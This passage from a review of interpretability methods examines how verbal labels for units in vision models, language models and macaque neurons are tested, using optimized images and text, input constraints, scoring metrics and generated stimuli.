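This defence works only for universal claims, not for claims about most photographs, and it depends on people agreeing about what a verbal label predicts. Borowski and colleagues' participants varied greatly in how intuitive they found synthesized images, and two people could disagree about whether the same swirl of fur and eyes counts as a dog head. If several judges who don't know the unit's response answered that question before the measurement, the hypothesis's defenders couldn't decide the answer afterwards.

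The remaining condition, that the optimized image is admissible, is the one that critics usually contest.

### Failures far from natural inputs

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) measured how badly encoding models of V4 fail on synthesized images. The study used models built from 38 networks and recordings of three macaques from the earlier attempt to control V4 neurons.

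One model used ResNet50 and was fitted to images of rendered objects. For new images of this type, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at more than 0.6 for 85 percent of the sites, and at no less than 0.4 for any site. For synthesized images, only 38 percent of the sites reached 0.6, and 40 percent fell below 0.4. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because Ren and Bashivan had kept only sites that responded consistently to repeated images.

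They also fitted the model to the synthesized images. It then predicted V4 responses to other synthesized images better, but failed almost completely on the rendered objects. So ResNet50 contains features that can predict V4 responses to either kind of image, but fitting to each kind gives different weights. One would expect this if certain features tend to occur together within each set, as wheels and windows do in photographs.

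A critic can say, with some truth, that the comparison exaggerates the problem because a search for extreme images selects those on which models err. But the original search used one encoding model, and networks with quite different designs showed the gap too. The stronger answer is that the neurons responded to these images repeatably, so a complete model has to account for those responses if it is to meet Carandini and colleagues' goal of predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli. The same models are still good at predicting responses to ordinary scenes.

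None of the common tests of object recognition on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as unusual photographs and drawings, predicted how well a network would model V4's responses to the synthesized images. Adversarially trained networks often did substantially better than others, although the most robust of them weren't reliably the best.

Another reason for discounting failures on altered images is the belief that only artificial networks react strongly to tiny changes. In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues tested this by making adversarial changes to images shown to monkeys and targeting the monkeys' visual neurons. They reported that the neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. Ordinary networks are more sensitive than either, so the belief is partly right. But a tuning hypothesis that ignores small, targeted changes may be incomplete for living neurons too.

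The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his critics disagree about deep networks as models of human vision, and much of the dispute is about which stimuli to use. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, replies to commentaries on their 2023 critique. It distinguishes studies that score a network's predictions over many images from controlled experiments, which vary some property to test a hypothesis. In the first kind of study, a network can score well because of a confound. For example, its texture features might predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape, because shape and texture are correlated in photographs. Even a perfect score wouldn't reveal this confound, whereas an image with the outline of one object and the texture of another would, although such an image isn't natural.

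Golan and colleagues defend a wider range of tests in their commentary. They argue that controlled experiments depend on the experimenter's theory and may miss what makes vision hard under realistic conditions. Large sets of natural images let researchers compare models broadly but may fail to separate them. They think many useful tests lie between these extremes. Bowers and colleagues ask what could lie between them, since an experiment either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or it doesn't.

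Controversial stimuli are a plausible answer because, unlike a collection of photographs, they target a disagreement between stated hypotheses, and the experimenter doesn't have to know in advance which image property causes it. However, the result shows which hypothesis failed without showing why. For example, the controversial faces varied in shape and skin texture together, so the networks' failures on them don't show which of the two they got wrong.

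Two other commentators, Love and Mok, see little use in falsifying models that everyone already knows are incomplete. They would rather ask which model is most probable given the data. Bowers and colleagues answer that this depends on which data count, and that current comparisons leave out many findings from psychology. Both points also apply to units. A short verbal label for a unit is almost certainly wrong for some inputs, so a single failure is less informative than a comparison with a rival label on the same inputs. But the choice of inputs can affect which label wins, as happened in the rankings of digit classifiers.

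### What each constraint lets through

In practice, researchers decide which inputs are admissible by restricting the search. These restrictions vary widely, and each one hides some errors.

The simplest is a norm ball, which allows any image within a fixed distance of a starting image x₀:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ρ

This distance is a poor guide to how different two images look to people. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing all of them by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9. Turning just five pixels from black to white moves it equally far. Painting out a car's windows over an area of 50 by 20 pixels, with an average change of 0.5, moves it by 27. A ball large enough to allow that informative change also allows static that changes every value by 0.07. A small ball excludes the painted windows but still allows faint static like the 1,000-pixel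 pattern.

A generator G replaces pixels with a code z, and the search follows

∇_z f(G(z)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓf

where J is the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. The multiplication by Jᵀ discards any part of the unit's gradient that the generator can't produce by small changes to its code. Because the code is far shorter than the list of colour values, that covers most directions. This removes most static, and it also hides a unit's real sensitivity to it. A generator trained on photographs may have just as much trouble making wheels without windows, in which case it preserves the correlation that the experimenter wanted to break. Text-to-image generators add biases of their own. Nor does a generator guarantee a natural result, as the monkey neuron's odd "face" showed.

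In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed fixing the image's frequency content. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength r and a phase φ that sets its position:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up. The strengths stay at their average over natural images, and the search changes only the phases. This keeps the search from filling an image with fine static, since fine waves are weak in natural images, but it doesn't make the image a plausible scene. Random phases produce a cloudy texture with natural frequency content. The constraint also excludes many useful test images. A striped grating puts all its strength into one wave, and a curve drawn on a blank background has a different mix of strengths from the natural average. The constraint would therefore rule out the stimuli Rust and Movshon favoured and the drawings Cammarata and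 colleagues used to test curve detectors.

Adversarial training restricts the network instead of the image. During training, the network has to give the right answer even after the worst small change δ:

minimize the average of max loss(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Adversarial training reduces sensitivity to faint static, so a search over all pixels is less likely to end in it. This is a legitimate way to get a better encoding model of a living neuron, and Ren and Bashivan's results support it. For an artificial unit, however, the adversarially trained copy is a different network, so a clear optimum for one of its units doesn't show what the original unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with more restricted structure to make optimized images more reliable, which makes sense for someone who hasn't chosen a network yet.

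The last option is to search natural images. Nobody can call a photograph from the training distribution inadmissible, and Borowski and colleagues' results show that people find photographs easy to use. But the search can only find combinations that someone has photographed, so it may miss the most informative ones.

| Constraint | What it lets through | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Small norm ball | Faint static | Large but meaningful changes, such as missing windows |
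| Generator | Odd blends of familiar things | Anything the generator can't make, including features it never separates |
| Fixed frequency content | Unnatural arrangements and cloudy textures | Gratings, plain drawings, unusual contrast |
| Adversarially trained network | Any pattern of pixels | The original unit's sensitivity to small changes |
| Natural images only | Features that always occur together | Combinations that are rare or absent in the collection |

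As in the two-feature example, a researcher can report the largest error under each constraint:

E(A) = max |h(x) − f(x)|, over all x in A

If every image in A also belongs to B, then E(A) can't exceed E(B). A hypothesis that fails on photographs therefore also fails on any larger set that contains them, whether or not that set includes static. Norm balls and generators can't be ordered this way, because each allows images that the other excludes. A hypothesis can pass under one and fail under the other, which a single accuracy score wouldn't show.

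## Hypotheses stated in words, 2021 to 2026

To measure a hypothesis's largest error on a set of inputs, a researcher needs a prediction for every input. Most hypotheses about units in language models are short phrases, such as "years between 2000 and 2003", which have no gradient for a search to follow. Searching over the inputs is also difficult because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and one token cannot be changed gradually into another.

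Researchers have worked around this in two ways. They optimize text by swapping whole tokens and compare the result with the label, or they have a second model write or draw inputs that fit the label and then measure the unit's response.

### One neuron, three descriptions

BERT, a language model from 2018, represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number in the model's final layer as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, they found a different pattern in each set of texts, although the model was the same. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from novels, somebody was taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

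Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that came from neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random sets. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four collections of text. The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets that came from random directions in the 768-dimensional space, about the same rate as for neurons. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron detects that theme.

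Bolukbasi and colleagues say the illusion arises partly because the collections of sentences occupy separate regions of BERT's representation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Nearby sentences tend to be about similar things, so those furthest along almost any direction share a theme. Annotator error may also contribute.

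*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) takes the result from Bolukbasi and colleagues to mean that none of the concepts found in the collections reflects what a neuron encodes. That goes a little too far, because they also found words whose frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction, sometimes in more than one collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one particular next word may escape the illusion, especially if their top examples come from several sources, but concedes that it could still occur.

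Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets, which would have exposed the song label.

### How gradients propose token swaps

A language model looks up each token in a table W, which holds one vector per token. Looking up row i gives the same result as multiplying W by a list eᵢ that has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The multiplication has a derivative, although the lookup does not. If gᵢ is the derivative of the unit's response with respect to entry i of that list, then replacing token a with token b at one position changes the response by approximately

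f(new) − f(old) ≈ g_b − g_a

One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap, or about 600,000 swaps for a 12-token prompt and a 50,000-token vocabulary.

The estimate can be badly wrong because swapping a token can change its vector by a large step, and the gradient is only reliable for small ones. Suppose that each token's vector is a single number u and the response is f = 1 − (u − 1)². At u = 0, the response is 0 and the slope is 2, so the gradient predicts a gain of 2 from a token at u = 1 and a gain of 6 from a token at u = 3. The actual changes are +1 and −3. The gradient is therefore useful for shortlisting tokens, but measuring their actual effects requires running the model on each candidate.

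Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, built their search on a method that Zou and colleagues had devised to attack language models. It goes as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each position in each prompt, shortlist the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
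4. Run the model on all the variants and keep the best ones.
5. Repeat 300 times, and every 30 rounds discard all but one prompt, which helps the search leave a local optimum.

This tries 76,800 variants and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

If "best" only meant the strongest response, the result would usually be gibberish, because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore maximize

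L(t) = f(t) − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁ … tᵢ)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The average in the second term is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. Ordinary passages of 12 tokens have a cross-entropy of 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues regard prompts below 6 as reasonably normal. The constant λ sets the price of being unreadable. Since no single price suits every unit, each of the eight prompts competes under a different λ.

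Two of their results show the trade-off. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" gave one neuron an activation of 7.34 at a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled prompt that also ended in "example" reached 10.16 at a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled prompt scores higher only if λ is below (10.16 − 7.34)/(8.16 − 3.48), or 0.60.

### What optimized text has shown

That neuron is in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. Its strongest responses suggest the label "example", but the search found that it also responds to "i.e.", "eg", "so if", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responds strongly to combinations that writers rarely produce, such as "ie example, if". Optimized prompts about as predictable as normal text raised its activation 1 to 1.5 units above its maximum on 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

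The result also depended heavily on the random start. Over 60 runs, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, the neuron responds to many things that have nothing to do with examples, so someone who did only one run and got a low maximum could have chosen a different label. For a neuron in layer 3, even the strongest prompts had no clear theme.

Optimization's advantage over searching ordinary text shrinks when the prompts have to be readable. Thompson and colleagues picked random directions in the model's activity and looked for text that aligned with them. Optimization did best without a limit on cross-entropy, but a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better when the limit was 6. Optimized text is therefore most useful for finding rare or strange triggers, or when a researcher wants to study only a few units without scanning a large collection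 of text.

Later work moved from neurons to features from sparse autoencoders. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested 205 of these features in *ContextBench*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o the label published on the website Neuronpedia, which a language model had written, and the known examples that activated the feature most strongly. They then asked GPT-4o to write text that would activate it. Text from Thompson and colleagues' method activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's text in 97 percent of cases, and more strongly than the known examples in 95 percent. All the texts had a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a fairly generous definition of readable.

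The search's win over GPT-4o doesn't refute the label, because only the search had access to the activations. Two individual cases are better evidence. The known examples for one feature were about recent celebrities, but optimized text about famous people of the past activated it more. Another feature fired mostly on the number "1", but its label misled GPT-4o into writing the wrong kind of text. The search, which didn't use the label, found the right kind.

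Graham and colleagues also tried two variants of the search to get it out of local optima. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. In the other, a second language model keeps the tokens that matter most and fills in new ones around them. This variant beat the original search on 60 percent of features and lost on 37 percent.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied why the search gets stuck by checking which of the swaps on the gradient's shortlist raised the activation. Swaps near the bottom of the list helped almost as often as swaps near the top, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Repeated runs from the same prompt typically reached activations that differed by a fifth of the highest activation in the reference text. Their method first builds prompts token by token from likely continuations and only then uses the gradient.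 It beat Thompson and colleagues' method on 79 percent of 486 features of Gemma 2 2B.

Adding the fluency penalty to a plain gradient search lowered the activations. Three raters judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. Strong activation was a better guide to a clear prompt than good grammar, and the penalty made no noticeable difference to the ratings.

This seems right for coming up with a label. But when a researcher tests a label, a defender can dismiss a string of fragments as an input the label was never meant to cover. In testing, the penalty therefore works like the image constraints described earlier, and a researcher can justify it even if it makes the prompts no clearer.

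### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A label can cover inputs that the unit ignores, and it can leave out inputs that the unit responds to. Optimized text mostly exposes the second error. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both. They treat a label E as a set of strings and read it as the claim that a neuron activates on a string if and only if the string belongs to the set. A Type I error is a string in the set on which the neuron stays silent. A Type II error is a string outside the set on which it fires. The corresponding scores are

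precision = (covered inputs that activate the neuron) / (all covered inputs)

recall = (covered inputs that activate the neuron) / (all inputs that activate it)

Even drawing up the set requires some decisions. Huang and colleagues point out, for example, that English speakers disagree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003.

They applied this to labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Bills and colleagues had produced about 300,000 of these labels in 2023 and scored each one by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label. The score was the correlation with the real activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6 percent, all with scores of at least 0.8, and built two test sets for each:

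- For Type I errors, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence.
- For Type II errors, a search through a large body of text found strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them.

A manual check found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid, and the researchers removed the rest. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons didn't respond to about a third of what their labels covered, and half of what activated them lay outside their labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, GPT-4's scores had almost no correlation with results on the new tests (−0.1).

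The recall figure may be a bit harsh, because Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as a response, and one could argue that the labels were only meant to cover strong ones. This argument is weaker for the Type I errors, where the neuron didn't respond at all to something its label covers.

High scores and low precision can coexist because the original score came from only ten passages, five with very strong activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. If a share q of all passages contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random passages does is

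1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is one in 10,000, the test has a 0.05 percent chance of including the year that would expose the error, so its severity against this error, in Mayo's terms, is almost zero. If the test passages come from the label instead, half of them contain "2001".

### Inputs written or drawn from the label

Several systems from 2026 do this automatically. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, label units in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers:

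1. Keep only units whose strong responses stand out clearly from their typical ones.
2. Take the 20 photographs that excite the unit most, crop them to the part that matters and sort the crops into clusters.
3. Give each cluster the two best-matching phrases from a fixed list.
4. Have a text-to-image model draw pictures of each phrase.
5. Compute the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that excite the unit more than 99 percent of ordinary photographs do.

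Two candidate labels for one unit, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", came from the photographs that activated it most strongly. Pictures of small round beards had an activation rate of 26 percent, and pictures of curly dense coats had a rate of 98 percent. The result is useful because both labels had seemed to fit the photographs.

For ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.3 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for the best earlier method. The comparison favors the new method because its last step discards every label with a below-average rate and averages the rest. For example, four labels with rates of 30, 60, 90 and 96 percent average 69 percent. Dropping the two worst raises the average to 93 percent, though no label has improved. Without this step, the method reached 72.9 percent, so about half of its lead comes from discarding labels. Discarding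 bad labels is sensible, but a fair comparison would have to include the number of units left without a label.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit's response to train the model that labels it. For each feature of a language model, the labelling model proposes several labels. Another language model writes texts that fit each label, and the label's reward is the strongest activation that any of its texts produces. Training favours labels with high rewards over plausible labels with lower ones.

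On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the resulting labels scored 46.1 percent on a measure of how reliably texts written from a label trigger the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21.0 percent, and labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38.9 and 40.0 percent. The new labels scored highest on this measure in all six combinations of model and layer, although in one of them they scored only 26.6 percent.

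A reward based on the single best text is easy to earn. If each text has a 10 percent chance of triggering the feature, ten texts have a 65 percent chance of including one that does. The reward also doesn't depend on how the feature responds to inputs outside the label. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label mentioned coding and web development, and a text written from it produced no activation. The new label named the Dart programming language and several of its libraries and terms. A text that contained most of those terms reached 135.5, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.6. The first label is clearly too broad or wrong, but the result doesn't show whether the feature responds to all Dart code or to just one of the terms.

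Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, produced labels for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 of macaque monkeys. For each neuron, they used a digital twin to find the 15 photographs with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted responses out of 1.2 million. They used a language model to turn descriptions of these photographs into one label for what activates the neuron and one for what suppresses it, then generated pictures from each label with an image generator. In V4, the activating pictures drove 96.1 percent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and the suppressing pictures pushed 97.6 percent below the 5th percentile. Activation worked about as well in V1, but only 56 percent of V1 neurons passed the test for suppression.

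The digital twin predicted all of these responses, and the monkeys never saw the new pictures. Lad and colleagues used the same twin to choose the photographs behind each label and to test the pictures made from it, so an error in the twin could make a wrong label look right. The threshold is also fairly low, since one natural image in twenty exceeds it. The team shifted, scaled and rotated the pictures to suit each neuron, which is reasonable for testing a description of content. For a V1 neuron that is selective for orientation, though, part of the success comes from the alignment and not from the words.

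### Setting two labels against each other

Checking each label separately can leave two good-looking labels for the same unit. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" probably show dogs, and a unit that responds to poodles would pass that test as well. To choose between labels A and B, a researcher can ask the generator for inputs that fit A but not B, and for others that fit B but not A. For the coat example, these could be a curly sheep and a poodle with a shaved coat. Adding inputs that fit both labels, and inputs that fit neither, covers the other possible explanations:

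| Input | Only A matters | Only B matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | Responds | Silent | Responds | Silent |
| B without A | Silent | Responds | Responds | Silent |
| A and B | Responds | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| Neither | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The inputs that fit both labels also work as a control. If the unit doesn't respond to them, either both labels are wrong or the generated inputs are flawed.

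This is a disagreement search in which the generator replaces the gradient. It has a simple guarantee when the labels make yes-or-no predictions and the researcher has fixed a threshold for what counts as a response. On any input where the labels disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that they disagree on a share d of the test inputs and that A is right on a share p of those. Then

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = d(2p − 1)

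because the inputs on which they agree cancel out. In the invented set of 10,000 photographs, "cars" and "wheels" disagree on 20, so d is 0.002 and the accuracies can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a set of generated pictures of wheels without cars, d is 1 and the difference can reach 100 points. Ten such pictures may be enough. If each were a fair coin toss between the labels, one particular label would win nine or more only about 1 percent of the time.

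When one label contains the other, researchers can test the pair in only one direction, by generating inputs that fit the broader label but not the narrower one. Every ordinary car has wheels, for example, so no normal picture fits "cars" without also fitting "wheels". The same is true of "dogs" and "pets". If the unit responds to pets that aren't dogs, "dogs" is too narrow, and if it doesn't respond, "pets" is too broad.

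The same approach works for text. Two possible labels for the Pythia neuron are "the word example" and "phrases that introduce an illustration". The neuron's responses to "eg" and "ejemplo" already count against the first label. A sentence such as "she set a good example" would test the second, because it contains the word but doesn't introduce an illustration. The controversial sentence pairs used earlier to compare language models follow the same logic, but a search could build them automatically because each model assigned a probability to every sentence.

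None of the systems above runs this test on rival labels:

| Test | Inputs that fit the label | Responses outside the label | Inputs that fit one label and exclude its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from a body of text | No |
| Graham and colleagues | Yes, from GPT-4o | Yes, by optimization | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| He and colleagues (training reward) | Yes | No | No |
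| Lad and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

He and colleagues come closest in one respect, because their training compares rival labels for the same feature. But each label gets its own texts, and a text written for one label may also fit another. Ji and colleagues' system, the SAEExplainer reward and the check on monkey neurons test only for confirmation. This is useful for rejecting labels whose stimuli fail to excite the unit, but it can't reveal that a label describes only a small part of what the unit responds to.

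Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA in 2024. Ji and colleagues describe it as an agent that combines software tools to run repeated experiments on units in vision models. Such an agent could test its labels severely, but only if it tries inputs that, under its current label, should not activate the unit.

### Scores that pass the wrong labels

A poorly chosen score can miss the same errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways to score a label and proposes two sanity checks. Both start from a list of the inputs that contain the concept. The Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half the entries to simulate a label that is too narrow, and the Extra Labels Test adds entries to simulate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall clearly in both tests.

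They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to pets. A larger version of their example makes the failures easier to see. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show pets and 50 of those show dogs, and that 200 photographs show animals of any kind, including the pets. The unit responds with 1 to every pet and 0 to everything else. The scores are then:

| Label | Precision | Recall | Mean difference | F1 | Overlap |
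|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The mean difference is the unit's average response to inputs with the concept minus its average response to inputs without it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Overlap is the number of inputs that both have the concept and excite the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

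"Dogs" gets the same precision as "pets", and "animals" gets the same recall as "pets". The mean difference is barely lower for "dogs", because the 50 other pets have little effect on an average over 9,950 photographs. F1 and overlap are lower for both "dogs" and "animals" than for "pets". In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, only F1, overlap, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both checks. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

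Ji and colleagues' activation rate is a form of precision, since it measures the share of pictures of the concept that excite the unit. A rate of 98 percent for "curly dense coat" would fit a unit that responds to curly coats, to all fur or to dogs in general. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, MAIA's evaluation and one that Singh and colleagues used for language in 2023 both rely on variants of the mean difference, which has a similar weakness. Scoring with the five strongest and five random passages, as Bills and colleagues did, also fails the checks.

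Correlation passed the sanity checks, even though the wheels hypothesis correlated with the car unit at 0.99 in the invented photographs. These results are compatible because the checks change half of a concept's entries, while "wheels" and "cars" differ on only 20 photographs. A good scoring method can detect a large mistake in the data, but it can't compensate for missing inputs.

To estimate recall, a researcher needs inputs that excite the unit whether or not the label covers them. A generator that works from the label can't supply these. Huang and colleagues searched ordinary text for such inputs, and optimized text can add triggers too rare for that search to find. Researchers can therefore use generation from the label to look for Type I errors and activation maximization to look for Type II errors.

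### What the generator adds

A unit may also respond differently to a picture because a generator made it. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) trained a network to recognize scenes and labeled the 64 units in its last hidden layer. They confirmed 24 of the labels with photographs from the web. For each real test image, they generated one picture from a list of the objects in the image and another from both the list and the image.

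When a confirmed label matched an object in the scene, the unit responded more strongly to the real image than to the generated picture in 66 percent of pairs for pictures based on the list, and in 74 percent for pictures based on the real image. The second set kept the layout of the original, so its higher figure suggests that missing objects aren't the whole explanation, although the two sets came from different versions of the generator. Blur and image compression didn't fully explain the stronger response to real images either, and a different generator gave similar results.

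Sen Sarma and colleagues also report much larger gaps, with the real image producing the stronger response in 92 to 96 percent of pairs. But those pairs include only units that responded to the real image at 80 percent or more of their maximum. Almost any second image, including another photograph, would produce a weaker response than one chosen this way, so the smaller figures are better evidence.

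This bias makes failures harder to interpret. If a unit doesn't respond to generated pictures of curly coats, the label may be wrong, or the pictures may lack a texture that the unit responds to. Testing the unit on photographs of curly coats would help show which is the case. The gap probably grows when the network is trained on unusual images. Ji and colleagues' method had an activation rate of 75.5 percent on a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4 percent on one trained on everyday scenes. The generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture.

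A disagreement test is less vulnerable to generated pictures weakening a unit's responses, because the pictures for both labels come from the same generator. Suppose a unit responds with 4 to photographs that fit only label A and 1 to photographs that fit only label B, and that using generated pictures halves both responses. The responses become 2 and 0.5, so A's is still higher. Testing each label separately against a threshold of 3 would reject both. The comparison can still give the wrong result if the generator draws one concept much better than the other.

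Generators also add things that weren't in the prompt. An image generator prompted for a curly coat will usually add an animal and a background, and the unit may be responding to those. This bias works in the opposite direction, helping a wrong label pass. It also threatens the disagreement test, since generators can have trouble separating features that usually go together. Someone who doesn't know the unit's response should therefore check every input against both labels and discard the ones that don't fit, much as Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences.

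With text, a researcher can also change one token at a time. Thompson and colleagues replaced each token in an optimized prompt with alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell, to see which tokens the response depends on. This test would suit the text about Dart. If removing one library name reduced the activation to zero while removing the others made little difference, the label should name that library instead of the whole language.
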